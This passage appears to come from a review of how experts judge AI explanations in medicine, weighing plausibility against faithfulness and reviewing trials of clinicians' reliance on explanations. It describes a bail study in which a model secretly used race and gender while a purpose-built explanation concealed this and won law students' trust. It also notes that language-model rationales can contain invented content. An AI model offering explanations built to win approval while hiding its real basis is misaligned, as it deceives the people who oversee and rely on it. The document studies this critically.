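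The paper concludes that experts base their trust on alignment and laypeople on faithfulness, but the evidence for laypeople is much weaker. On X-rays, chance could easily explain the students' small preference for high F-scores (p = 0.15 and p = 0.68). Faithfulness also mattered to the doctors. When the heatmap was aligned, a high F-score raised their trust by 0.82 points, though the result narrowly missed the threshold for significance (p = 0.0026).

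Han and colleagues also say that laypeople "correctly" focus on faithfulness, which is too generous. Participants had to decide whether to recommend the model, but a high F-score shows only that the explanation is faithful to the model. If a faithful explanation shows that the model is bad, that is a reason to reject it.

The paper's statistics contain some errors. The researchers ran 36 tests, so they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 36, which gives about 0.0014. The paper prints 0.0001, but the results it marks as significant fit 0.0014. It also reports the same two test statistics, 5.78 and 4.5, for the doctors on X-rays and for one of the groups on monarchs and viceroys, although the average effects differ. One pair is probably a copying error, so the exact significance of the doctors' results is uncertain.

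Han and colleagues say that for each task they kept only experts who classified all four images correctly and only laypeople who classified all four incorrectly. Someone guessing between two answers gets all four wrong one time in 16, so the rule should have left one or two of the 22 students in the X-ray task. Yet the students' averages look like whole numbers divided by 22, which suggests that the analysis kept all 22. The rule for doctors also limits the results to those who found the X-rays easy, and doctors who are less sure of the diagnosis might rely less on alignment.

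The researchers drew the heatmaps by hand to be clearly right or clearly wrong, whereas many real heatmaps are partly right. Real explanations also rarely come with a faithfulness score like the F-score these doctors ignored, so a cardiologist's approval in an ordinary interview probably depends on plausibility even more than theirs did.

### How much an approval should change a researcher's mind

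If experts approve of unfaithful explanations almost as often as faithful ones, their approval is weak evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that an explanation is faithful, and cardiologists approve of 90% of faithful explanations and 80% of unfaithful ones. After one cardiologist approves, the probability that it is faithful is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

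The approval raised the researcher's belief by three percentage points. If cardiologists approved only 20% of unfaithful explanations, the same calculation would give 82%.

| Faithful explanations approved | Unfaithful explanations approved | Belief in faithfulness after an approval | Belief in faithfulness after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
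| 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |

These rates are invented, but the table shows which numbers a study needs. A paper that reports 90% approval could match any of the first three rows. The researchers can find out which one only if they show experts some explanations that they themselves know to be unfaithful.

In the second row, a rejection changes the researcher's belief much more than an approval does, because the cardiologists approve of nearly everything. The last row describes a faulty model. Its faithful explanations look odd, so experts approve of fewer of them, and their approval becomes a reason to suspect that an explanation is unfaithful.

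Interviewing more experts strengthens the evidence if their mistakes are independent. For ten such cardiologists, the probability that all ten approve would be 0.9¹⁰ = 35% for a faithful explanation and 0.8¹⁰ = 11% for an unfaithful one. Ten approvals would then raise the researcher's belief that the explanation is faithful from 50% to 76%.

Cardiologists' mistakes are not independent. They all learned that NT-proBNP rises in heart failure, so they may all approve of any explanation that puts it first. Suppose 90% of faithful explanations and 80% of unfaithful ones put it first, and every cardiologist approves of exactly those. If one of ten cardiologists approves, the other nine will too, whether or not the explanation is faithful. A researcher who started out 50% confident that the explanation was faithful would be 53% confident after one approval, and still 53% confident after ten or a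 hundred.

Real experts fall between these extremes because they differ in experience and in how closely they read. A large panel is still useful for estimating how many other cardiologists would find the explanation convincing. A researcher who wants to know whether the explanation is faithful would learn more from a computational test, or another check that can go wrong for different reasons than the experts can.

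*Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of a model that predicts risks in pregnancy, describes the model's explanations as "clinician-validated" in its subtitle. Fourteen clinicians in Bangladesh each chose between types of explanation for three cases, and they preferred the hybrid type, which combines methods, in 30 of the 42 choices. The clinicians had similar backgrounds, as all had less than five years of clinical experience and ten worked in teaching hospitals. Their choices suggest which type of explanation junior clinicians prefer, but they do not show whether the explanations describe the model accurately.

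### Explanations built to win approval

A developer who knows what experts want to see in an explanation can show it to them without changing the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates, and most wanted it to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates.

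They also built three explanations of the model. Both the model and the explanations were sets of readable if-then rules. One explanation mentioned the jail terms and court dates but neither race nor gender, and it still gave the same answer as the model for 98.2% of defendants. This is possible because other facts about a person can stand in for race, as a postcode often does. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the extreme case with two inputs that are always equal. If the model uses one and the explanation names the other, their answers match every time, even though the model never uses the input in the explanation.

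Forty-one of the students then saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and court dates only | 88% |

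Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1% is one person in eleven. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is still far too large to be due to chance. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning did not protect them.

The 98.2% fidelity score measures whether the explanation and the model give the same answers, but not whether they use the same inputs. The F-score has a similar weakness, so even a doctor who took it seriously could have approved an explanation that named the wrong inputs. A faithfulness check therefore has to test the inputs directly.

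Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead, but a well-meaning team could mislead people by accident. It might ask experts what a good explanation contains, revise its method until they approve, and report that approval as validation. Each revision makes the explanations more convincing, whether or not it makes them more faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because an explainer who wants to persuade may have different interests from a listener who wants to know how the model works.

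Another six students could explore the model through different explanations, such as by asking which rules it used for defendants of each race. Only one trusted it. Six people are too few to establish a rate, but the result suggests that experts are harder to mislead when they can look for the fault they suspect.

### Should plausibility be a criterion at all?

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh examine six reasons for preferring plausible explanations and reject each as a justification for using plausibility as a criterion. They assume that the explanations are already reasonably faithful, so their argument does not depend on deception like that in the bail study.

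Jin and colleagues accept that plausible explanations are easier to understand, but argue that an explanation doesn't have to be plausible to be understood. They imagine a model that recognises bees by the flowers around them. A heatmap over the flowers may confuse people, but a caption naming the flowers would let anyone see what the model is doing and that it is a poor way to recognise a bee.

Experts can understand an explanation without finding it plausible. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, disagree, arguing that people cannot make sense of an explanation unless it is plausible. They give the example of a model that classifies a pupil as disengaged because she did well on a problem, and call this nonsensical. But a teacher would understand that explanation, and would therefore know that something was wrong with the model. The teacher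 needs to be familiar with the terms of the explanation, even if its conclusion is unfamiliar. Similarly, a cardiologist can evaluate "her creatinine lowered the risk", however odd it sounds, but cannot evaluate "component 17 lowered the risk". An interviewer should therefore ask separately whether the expert understands the explanation and whether she agrees with it.

**An explanation's plausibility can be weak evidence that it makes the model more transparent.** Jin and colleagues equate transparency with faithfulness, and use a causal diagram to argue that, once the explanation is fixed, its plausibility carries no further information about its faithfulness. This goes slightly too far, because the diagram has no link between what doctors know and what the model has learned, even though both learn from patients. If a model is accurate, a cardiologist's knowledge of heart failure gives some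 hint of what the model probably uses. The hint may be weak, as it would be if experts approved 90% of faithful explanations and 80% of unfaithful ones.

Jin and colleagues distinguish trust in a single prediction from trust in the system as a whole. A plausible explanation increases a user's trust in the prediction even when the prediction is wrong, and a user who later discovers the mistake may stop trusting the system.

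They support the first step with data from 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours on MRI scans with a model's help. The surgeons rated how well each heatmap matched their clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. The average was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model's and 3.82 when it did not. Jin and colleagues interpret this as plausibility causing agreement, but agreement could also affect the ratings, since a surgeon who has already decided that the model is wrong will probably rate its heatmap low.

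They also prove that trust of this kind cannot make a doctor and a model better together than the better of the two alone. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time, the doctor is right 75% of the time, and she accepts 80% of its predictions whether or not they are correct. Their joint accuracy is

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 75% = 83%

which is worse than the model's. If plausibility varied with correctness, so that she accepted 95% of right predictions and 40% of wrong ones, joint accuracy would be about 91%. The calculation assumes that a doctor who rejects a prediction decides as if she had never seen it, and that she is equally accurate on cases the model gets right and wrong. Real doctors are less tidy, but the example shows that more acceptance helps only if it is selective.

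**People judge one another's explanations by plausibility.** Jin and colleagues argue that human explanations should not be the standard for a model that reaches its decisions differently. They compare an explanation method to a microscope, which should show what is on the slide regardless of what the viewer expected.

**Plausible explanations show that the model has learned what experts know.** This is the best reason for asking experts, and Jin and colleagues largely accept it. If the explanation method stays the same and its heatmaps move from the background to the tumour as the model trains, the model has probably improved. Pinto and Paquette similarly say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model.

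Problems arise when researchers keep the same model and choose between explanation methods by plausibility. Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods on the same brain-tumour task and found that the more plausible methods produced more misleading explanations, which they defined as plausible explanations of wrong predictions. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a method that makes all its explanations more plausible necessarily does so for wrong predictions too. But it shows that selecting for plausibility doesn't protect against misleading explanations.

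The evidence is mixed on whether plausible explanations accompany correct predictions. If they did, clinicians could treat an implausible explanation as a warning. Jin and colleagues cite their earlier work, which found no difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions in two imaging tasks. But they also report correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions in brain-tumour grading, so the answer may depend on the task and the measure. Rather than reject plausibility altogether, they sensibly accept that it can be a useful intermediate measure where researchers have shown that it varies with something that matters, such as correctness.

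Experts may also catch errors that laypeople miss, an advantage the six reasons leave out. A doctor may spot flawed reasoning or invented content in a language model's rationale when its technical vocabulary would convince a layperson, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable*. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin disease experiments in which experienced physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than lay participants did.

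### Heatmaps at three sites

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested the link between plausibility and correctness on a much larger scale. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested both models at the NIH and at two new sites, Stanford Hospital and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. Each model decided whether 25,554 X-rays showed each of up to twelve abnormalities, which made 303,768 decisions.

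The researchers measured plausibility by computer, dividing the share of the heatmap's weight on the chest by the chest's share of the image. If 90% of the weight falls on a chest that fills 60% of the image, the score is 1.5. An evenly spread heatmap scores 1.

They then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct alarm had a more plausible heatmap than a randomly chosen false one. If plausibility were unrelated to whether an alarm was correct, the result would be 50%.

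| Site | Plausibility, convolutional network | Plausibility, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 48% | 52% |
| Stanford | 49% | 54% |
| Hanoi | 62% | 52% |

The model's own confidence did better, at 61% to 69% depending on the site and model. When Chapagai and colleagues added plausibility to an error detector based on confidence, the detector hardly improved anywhere, and it got worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi. The detector had learned to treat plausibility as a sign of error because more plausible heatmaps went with slightly more errors at the NIH once confidence was taken into account, but in Hanoi they went with fewer errors.

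This reversal probably comes more from the mix of patients than from the heatmaps. When the researchers compared alarms for the same abnormality, plausibility was nearly useless at both sites. But a radiologist who learned to trust tidy heatmaps at one hospital would not know whether it was safe to do so at the next.

According to Chapagai and colleagues, a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles disease. The heatmap therefore highlights the chest just as it would for a real case, which makes the mistake look convincing. A radiologist would notice at once if the heatmap highlighted a printed label on the X-ray, but most of the model's mistakes are not of that kind.

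However, the measure of plausibility is crude. It records whether the heatmap is on the chest, and more than 97% of the convolutional network's alarms scored above 1. A radiologist would ask whether the heatmap highlights the correct part of the correct lung, and might detect errors that this measure misses. The NIH labels, which software extracted from written reports, also contain mistakes, so some of the "false" alarms in that dataset were probably correct. The study makes it hard to assume that a plausible heatmap signals a correct prediction. But the researchers did not show the heatmaps to radiologists, so the study does not settle how well an expert's own judgement of plausibility would identify correct predictions.

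### When experts reject a faithful explanation

Experts who approve explanations that match what they know will also reject some that deserve attention. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, demonstrated this problem using a model that recognises handwritten digits by adding up a contribution from each pixel. These contributions are the model's whole calculation, so listing them is a faithful explanation. Wang and Wang scored the model's explanations with the Pointing Game, a common test that checks whether the most important pixel lies on the object, and they passed every time.

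Wang and Wang then changed the model so that the top-left corner of the image contributed most to the score of every digit. All ten scores rose by the same amount, so the model predicted the same digits and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The explanations were as faithful as before, but their Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%. They conclude that when a faithful explanation conflicts with human knowledge, the model is the source of the conflict.

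They are right about where the oddity came from, but a person who rejected the new explanation would have a point. The corner raised every digit's score equally, so it did not affect the model's choice of a 7 over a 1. People who call an explanation irrelevant may mean that it doesn't address what they wanted to know.

A rejection is even harder to interpret when the model has found something new. Suppose the heart-failure model gives a large weight to a slight fall in sodium that cardiologists usually ignore. If twelve cardiologists call this implausible, their rejections are no more independent than approvals would be, because they share the same training.

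After such a rejection, the researcher should test whether the explanation is faithful to the model. If it is not, the explanation method is at fault and the cardiologists' objection was useful. If the model does rely on sodium, the researcher should next check whether the pattern holds in patients from another hospital. A pattern caused by one hospital's habits, such as when its nurses take blood, will often disappear there, while a pattern in the disease itself is more likely to remain.

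### When two explanations conflict

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, and experts then have to choose between them or ignore the conflict. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units how they would respond to such a conflict. The clinicians saw alerts for two patients whose deterioration the model had correctly predicted. Each alert came with the three main factors according to each of two methods. For one patient, one method ranked first the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, while the other did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the sign that had triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

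The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much. Three said different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision, and six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because staff would examine the patient anyway. Twelve of the fourteen linked their trust to how well the system agreed with their own thinking, and one doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth".

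One senior doctor compared the conflict between the two explanations to ordinary medicine, where different pieces of evidence can support the same conclusion. The comparison works if the explanations are about the patient, who may have both a fast pulse and low oxygen, but not if they are about the model, which made one calculation that the two methods explain differently. Both explanations could still be partly right, because the methods define importance in different ways. But a clinician who chooses the one that fits her own thinking has no evidence that it is more faithful to the model.

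Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians tolerate conflicting explanations as long as the prediction is accurate. However, all the predictions in the study were accurate, and on a ward nobody knows whether a prediction is accurate when the alert appears. If the model had raised a false alarm, one of the two methods might have highlighted a factor that the nurse could see was wrong, such as a blood pressure reading from a loose cuff, while the other produced a reason she expected. The conflict would then have been a useful warning, and a nurse who chose the familiar explanation would have missed it.

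## Testing whether explanations improve experts' decisions

An explanation can lead an expert to say that it helps, to give different reasons for her decision, or to make a better decision. Interview studies usually measure whether experts say an explanation helps, but readers often treat the results as evidence that it improves decisions.

Suppose the cardiologist first writes that the 74-year-old patient's main problem is her kidneys, and leaves her treatment unchanged. After seeing the SHAP chart, the cardiologist calls it helpful, thinks better of the software and adds NT-proBNP to her reasons, but still doesn't change the treatment. If she had raised the patient's diuretic dose, the researcher would still have to find out whether that was the right decision.

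In their review of healthcare studies, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish perceived from measured performance. In some studies, researchers asked clinicians whether explanations would make their diagnoses more accurate, while in others they compared clinicians' accuracy with and without the AI's support.

Experts' opinions can mislead, whether they favour AI explanations or doubt AI advice. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians. While 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, 50% trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods they saw. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues on clinicians who say they are sceptical of AI advice but rely on it anyway.

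### Joining the interview to an experiment

The staged interview described earlier is a small before-and-after experiment, but the expert may change her answer because she has had more time to think. A randomised comparison removes this problem. Six of twelve cardiologists, chosen at random, see the first patient's prediction with an explanation, and the other six see the prediction alone. For the second patient, they swap. The interviewer asks everyone the same questions, so the researcher also learns the reasons for their decisions.

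An interview study is usually too small to measure the benefit, however. Suppose experts are right 75% of the time with the prediction alone, and the explanation raises this to 80%. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the researcher needs about 1,100 decisions with the explanation and 1,100 without. Twelve cardiologists who each judge ten patients supply 60 of each, which is enough to detect a rise to about 93%. (These figures treat all decisions as independent, which is only roughly true when each expert makes several.)

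In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6), and practice may have contributed to it because the explanations always came last.

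The researchers also measured how far the model moved each clinician, using the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its answer. The cardiologist who went from 15% to 25% on seeing a prediction of 38% has a weight of 10/23, or 0.43. When she moved to 30% after seeing the explanation, her weight rose to 0.65. The ten clinicians' average weight was 0.65 with the estimate alone and 0.71 with the explanation, not a significant change. Their confidence in their own answers rose slightly but significantly, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5.

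One of the study's results supports asking experts for their opinion, because the clinicians seem to have known whether the explanations were helping. Those who agreed most strongly that the explanations had helped them also tended to improve their estimates most when the explanations appeared, with a correlation of 0.74. But with ten people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The clinicians also gave their opinions after using the explanations for 65 images, whereas many interviewees see one or two. Nicolson and colleagues point to an earlier study of prescribing by Nagendran and colleagues, which found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

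### The favourite explanation and the wrong diagnosis

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared opinion and performance in a much larger study, *Fool Me Once?*. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays. For each one, a model suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely, maybe or not present.

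Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation, or with both. The same classifier made all the suggestions, and the researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were correct. They told participants that each condition used a different AI model, and participants ranked the four supposed models afterwards.

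| Condition | Mean rank (1 is best) | Share who ranked it first | Average time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 1.85 | 39% | 42.8 seconds |
| Written explanation and saliency map | 2.05 | 40% | 43.1 seconds |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14% | 36.0 seconds |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 7% | 39.6 seconds |

The participants also guessed that the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations. Researchers running an interview study would have recommended written explanations and probably dropped the saliency maps.

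Accuracy over all 80 cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers separated the model's right suggestions from its wrong ones. When the model was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with saliency maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. They were over-relying on the model, or following it when it was wrong.

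An overall average can hide a loss of this size. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the cases, so a gain of only 2.7 points on the other 70% would cancel it. The net effect also depends on the model's accuracy. If the same two effects held, written explanations would produce a net gain of 1.8 points with a model that was right 90% of the time, and a net loss of 1.8 points with one that was right half the time. Researchers therefore have another reason to report results for right and wrong predictions separately.

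Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Correct information helped participants when the AI's suggestion was right but hurt them when the suggestion was wrong. This makes sense because a written explanation can describe a real shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. When wrong suggestions came with relatively accurate written explanations, participants agreed with them 10.1 points more often than with no explanation. Poor saliency maps had the opposite effect. Participants who correctly rejected a suggestion rated the map as more useful when it was less accurate, presumably because a badly placed map had made them suspicious.

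Participants also rated how useful each explanation was as they went. They rated written explanations highest throughout, even though this format gave no overall benefit and did worse than the alternatives when the model was wrong. The ratings still had some value, because participants gave higher ones when their own answer was correct. The gap between perceived and actual usefulness did not differ significantly between the types of explanation, so the study does not show that written explanations distort people's sense of usefulness more than saliency maps do.

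Some of these effects lost significance when Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. The answers that counted as correct are also uncertain. The three radiologists set them by majority vote, and their pairwise kappas were only 0.45 to 0.50, even though the researchers had removed the cases with the most disagreement.

### Explanations as protection against a biased model

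Regulators have called for explanations partly so that clinicians can catch a model's errors. A randomised trial in 13 US states tested this idea with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

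Each clinician then saw predictions for six more patients. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. Each clinician was randomly assigned to see the predictions alone or with image-based explanations. The table gives the change from 73.0% in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
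| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard one did good, and explanations offset little of that harm. They reduced it by 2.3 points (calculated before rounding), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Explanations might therefore increase the harm slightly or remove more than half of it. The trial does rule out that these explanations would help clinicians recognize a biased model's errors well enough to do as well as they would have done without the model.

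Specialists over-rely on AI too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested categories for 50 mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced radiologists' from 79.7% to 19.8%. Hospital software may be wrong less often, which could make its mistakes harder to notice. The most experienced radiologists were misled less, but senior specialists on a panel still cannot assume that they would catch the model's mistakes.

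### Rationales, citations and better decisions

The most favourable recent result for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone, and the other three saw output from GPT-4, an older language model. Of these three, one group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

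Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The groups that had AI support found it about equally helpful, so asking their opinions would not have shown which format worked best.

Part of the advantage came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning. But when they included only patients for whom the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect. That comparison used fewer cases and left out those in which the AI's advice made the most difference, so it does not prove that the reasoning was useless.

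Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists accepted 63% to 80% of wrong diagnoses with the list and 30% with step-by-step reasoning, which is about the same as the 25% to 31% they accepted with little or no explanation. They also don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely, since they accepted 91% of correct diagnoses when the reasoning was correct and 94% when it was not.

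Explanations can raise the total number of good decisions without helping people spot errors. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance, defined as accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. This combined score can rise simply because people accept more advice, if most of the advice is good. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper rightly warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

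Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting two rates: how often experts who were wrong switch to the model's correct answer, and how often experts who were right keep their answer when the model is wrong. Both should be high. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) reported both rates in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study of 46 physicians in dermatology who answered 16 questions each. After giving an answer, each physician saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own.

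The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The sources seem to have influenced both kinds of change.

| Situation | Physician thought a source supported the model's answer | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

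Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk, and it was one for the 15 physicians' answers lost in the bottom left cell. But apparent support from a source was a good clue that the model was right. On questions that three physicians had rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. If the physicians had ignored the sources, they would have lost more correct answers than they saved.

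The table also can't show that the sources caused the changes. Whether an answer seemed well supported was not randomized, and a physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. To measure the effect of the sources, the researchers would have had to hide them from a random half of the physicians.

The type of explanation may also matter. In medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues found several studies that linked explanations based on examples or concepts to better decisions as well as better opinions. Feature attributions more often improved only opinions, and their effect on decisions was less clear. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias.

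### Real explanations against sham ones

If people decide differently with an explanation than without one, they might be responding to the mere presence of a reason rather than to its content. Comparing the real explanation with a sham one tests for this. Three recent studies used sham explanations, but none involved domain experts.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recruited 189 lay people online and asked them to choose the best ages for hypothetical Americans to start claiming a Social Security pension. After each practice decision, one group saw only the right answer. A second group also saw a sham explanation, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The third saw a real one, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase their monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without any help.

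The same team had earlier used this design in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) to teach chess tactics to online workers. The workers might read in a sham explanation that a move was the most advantageous, and in a real one that it attacked the king and rook at once.

The third study, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), used written narratives about forecasts of a household's electricity consumption. The sham narrative described the forecast for a different week. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, took the place of all human readers and estimated how large each forecast's error was.

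| Study and measure | Decision-makers | No explanation | Sham | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions: average error in years (lower is better) | 189 lay people | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |
| Chess: average score per puzzle | 70 online workers, after exclusions | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Electricity: share of correct answers | Two language models | 0.450 | 0.458 | 0.479 |

In the pension study, people were as satisfied with the agent that gave sham explanations as with the one that gave real ones, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. But those given real explanations made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses in the test. They also earned significantly more than people given no explanation, though the difference in error narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). People given sham explanations did no better than those given none.

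The chess study had a similar result. People given real explanations scored higher on the test than those given sham ones, but satisfaction did not differ significantly. Those given real explanations did not score significantly higher than those given none. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, which makes the scores less reliable. People given sham explanations did better during practice than those given none, but afterwards they did worst of all. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the sham explanations made them overconfident.

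These two studies measured what people learned and could later use on their own, whereas a cardiologist normally has the explanation in front of her while she decides. She may also be harder to satisfy than a lay person. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from experts in the task. Their result shows that lay people's satisfaction ratings can fail to reflect a real difference in quality, so researchers have good reason to run the same check on specialists before relying on their approval.

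The electricity study is weaker evidence about people. The differences in accuracy were not significant, and the language models already had the SHAP values that the narratives put into words, so the narratives could add little. The most worrying result came from a separate test in which Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the forecasting model's inputs. The language models flagged 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they had no narrative, but only 15% when they had a fluent account of the corrupted values. A polished rationale based on a mislabelled blood sample might mislead a doctor in the same way, but this would need to be tested with doctors.

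### Why experts followed or overruled the model

A trial can show that an expert's decision changed but not what she was thinking, and recording only whether she accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation may misdescribe what she did. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians made decisions about sepsis with an AI's help, and explanations generally increased their confidence in it. But the clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another, which the paper calls negotiation.

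In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment before the study began, and the physicians' decisions were scored against these ratings. The physicians saw either one recommended treatment, a few options to consider or a few options to avoid. The trial compared these formats but did not compare giving explanations with giving none.

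Physicians who saw one recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the advice. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as slightly more fluid with the same vasopressor. These choices were much more often optimal than choices further from the recommendation. Counting them as rejections would suggest that the AI had not influenced them. Physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a recommendation did not do significantly better, so the AI may have helped them only a little.

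The physicians' written comments suggest how it might have helped. Of the 158 physicians who commented, seven said that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of these had seen a single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Seven comments are too few to establish the cause, but Sivaraman and colleagues could test it by showing some physicians a recommendation and asking others only to reconsider the case. Another 23 physicians complained that they wanted to know what to do, not what to avoid, and designers can act on that complaint immediately.

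Comments can also explain why the same explanation helps one expert and hinders another. Among the ten clinicians who estimated fetal age, one agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. The clinicians' age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Some wrote that the explanations had improved their understanding. Others found them confusing, and one had lost interest in the algorithm's output. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations did not match how these clinicians judge fetal age by eye, which would fit specialists' tendency to distrust unfamiliar reasons.

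Interviews are most useful when researchers use the trial's results to choose which decisions to ask about. In the dermatology study, an interviewer could have asked physicians about the 110 wrong answers they corrected and the 23 correct answers they abandoned. The question "What made you change your mind?" would work for both, as long as the interviewer didn't reveal which changes were mistakes. If physicians gave the same reason for both kinds of change, for instance that a source described a similar rash, that reason wouldn't help them decide when to trust the model. If the mistakes came mostly from physicians who had read only a source's title, the designer could display the relevant passage instead. Researchers could then run a second randomised comparison, showing the passage to half of the physicians, to test whether the physicians had correctly identified what misled them.

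## Tasks that let experts show an explanation is wrong

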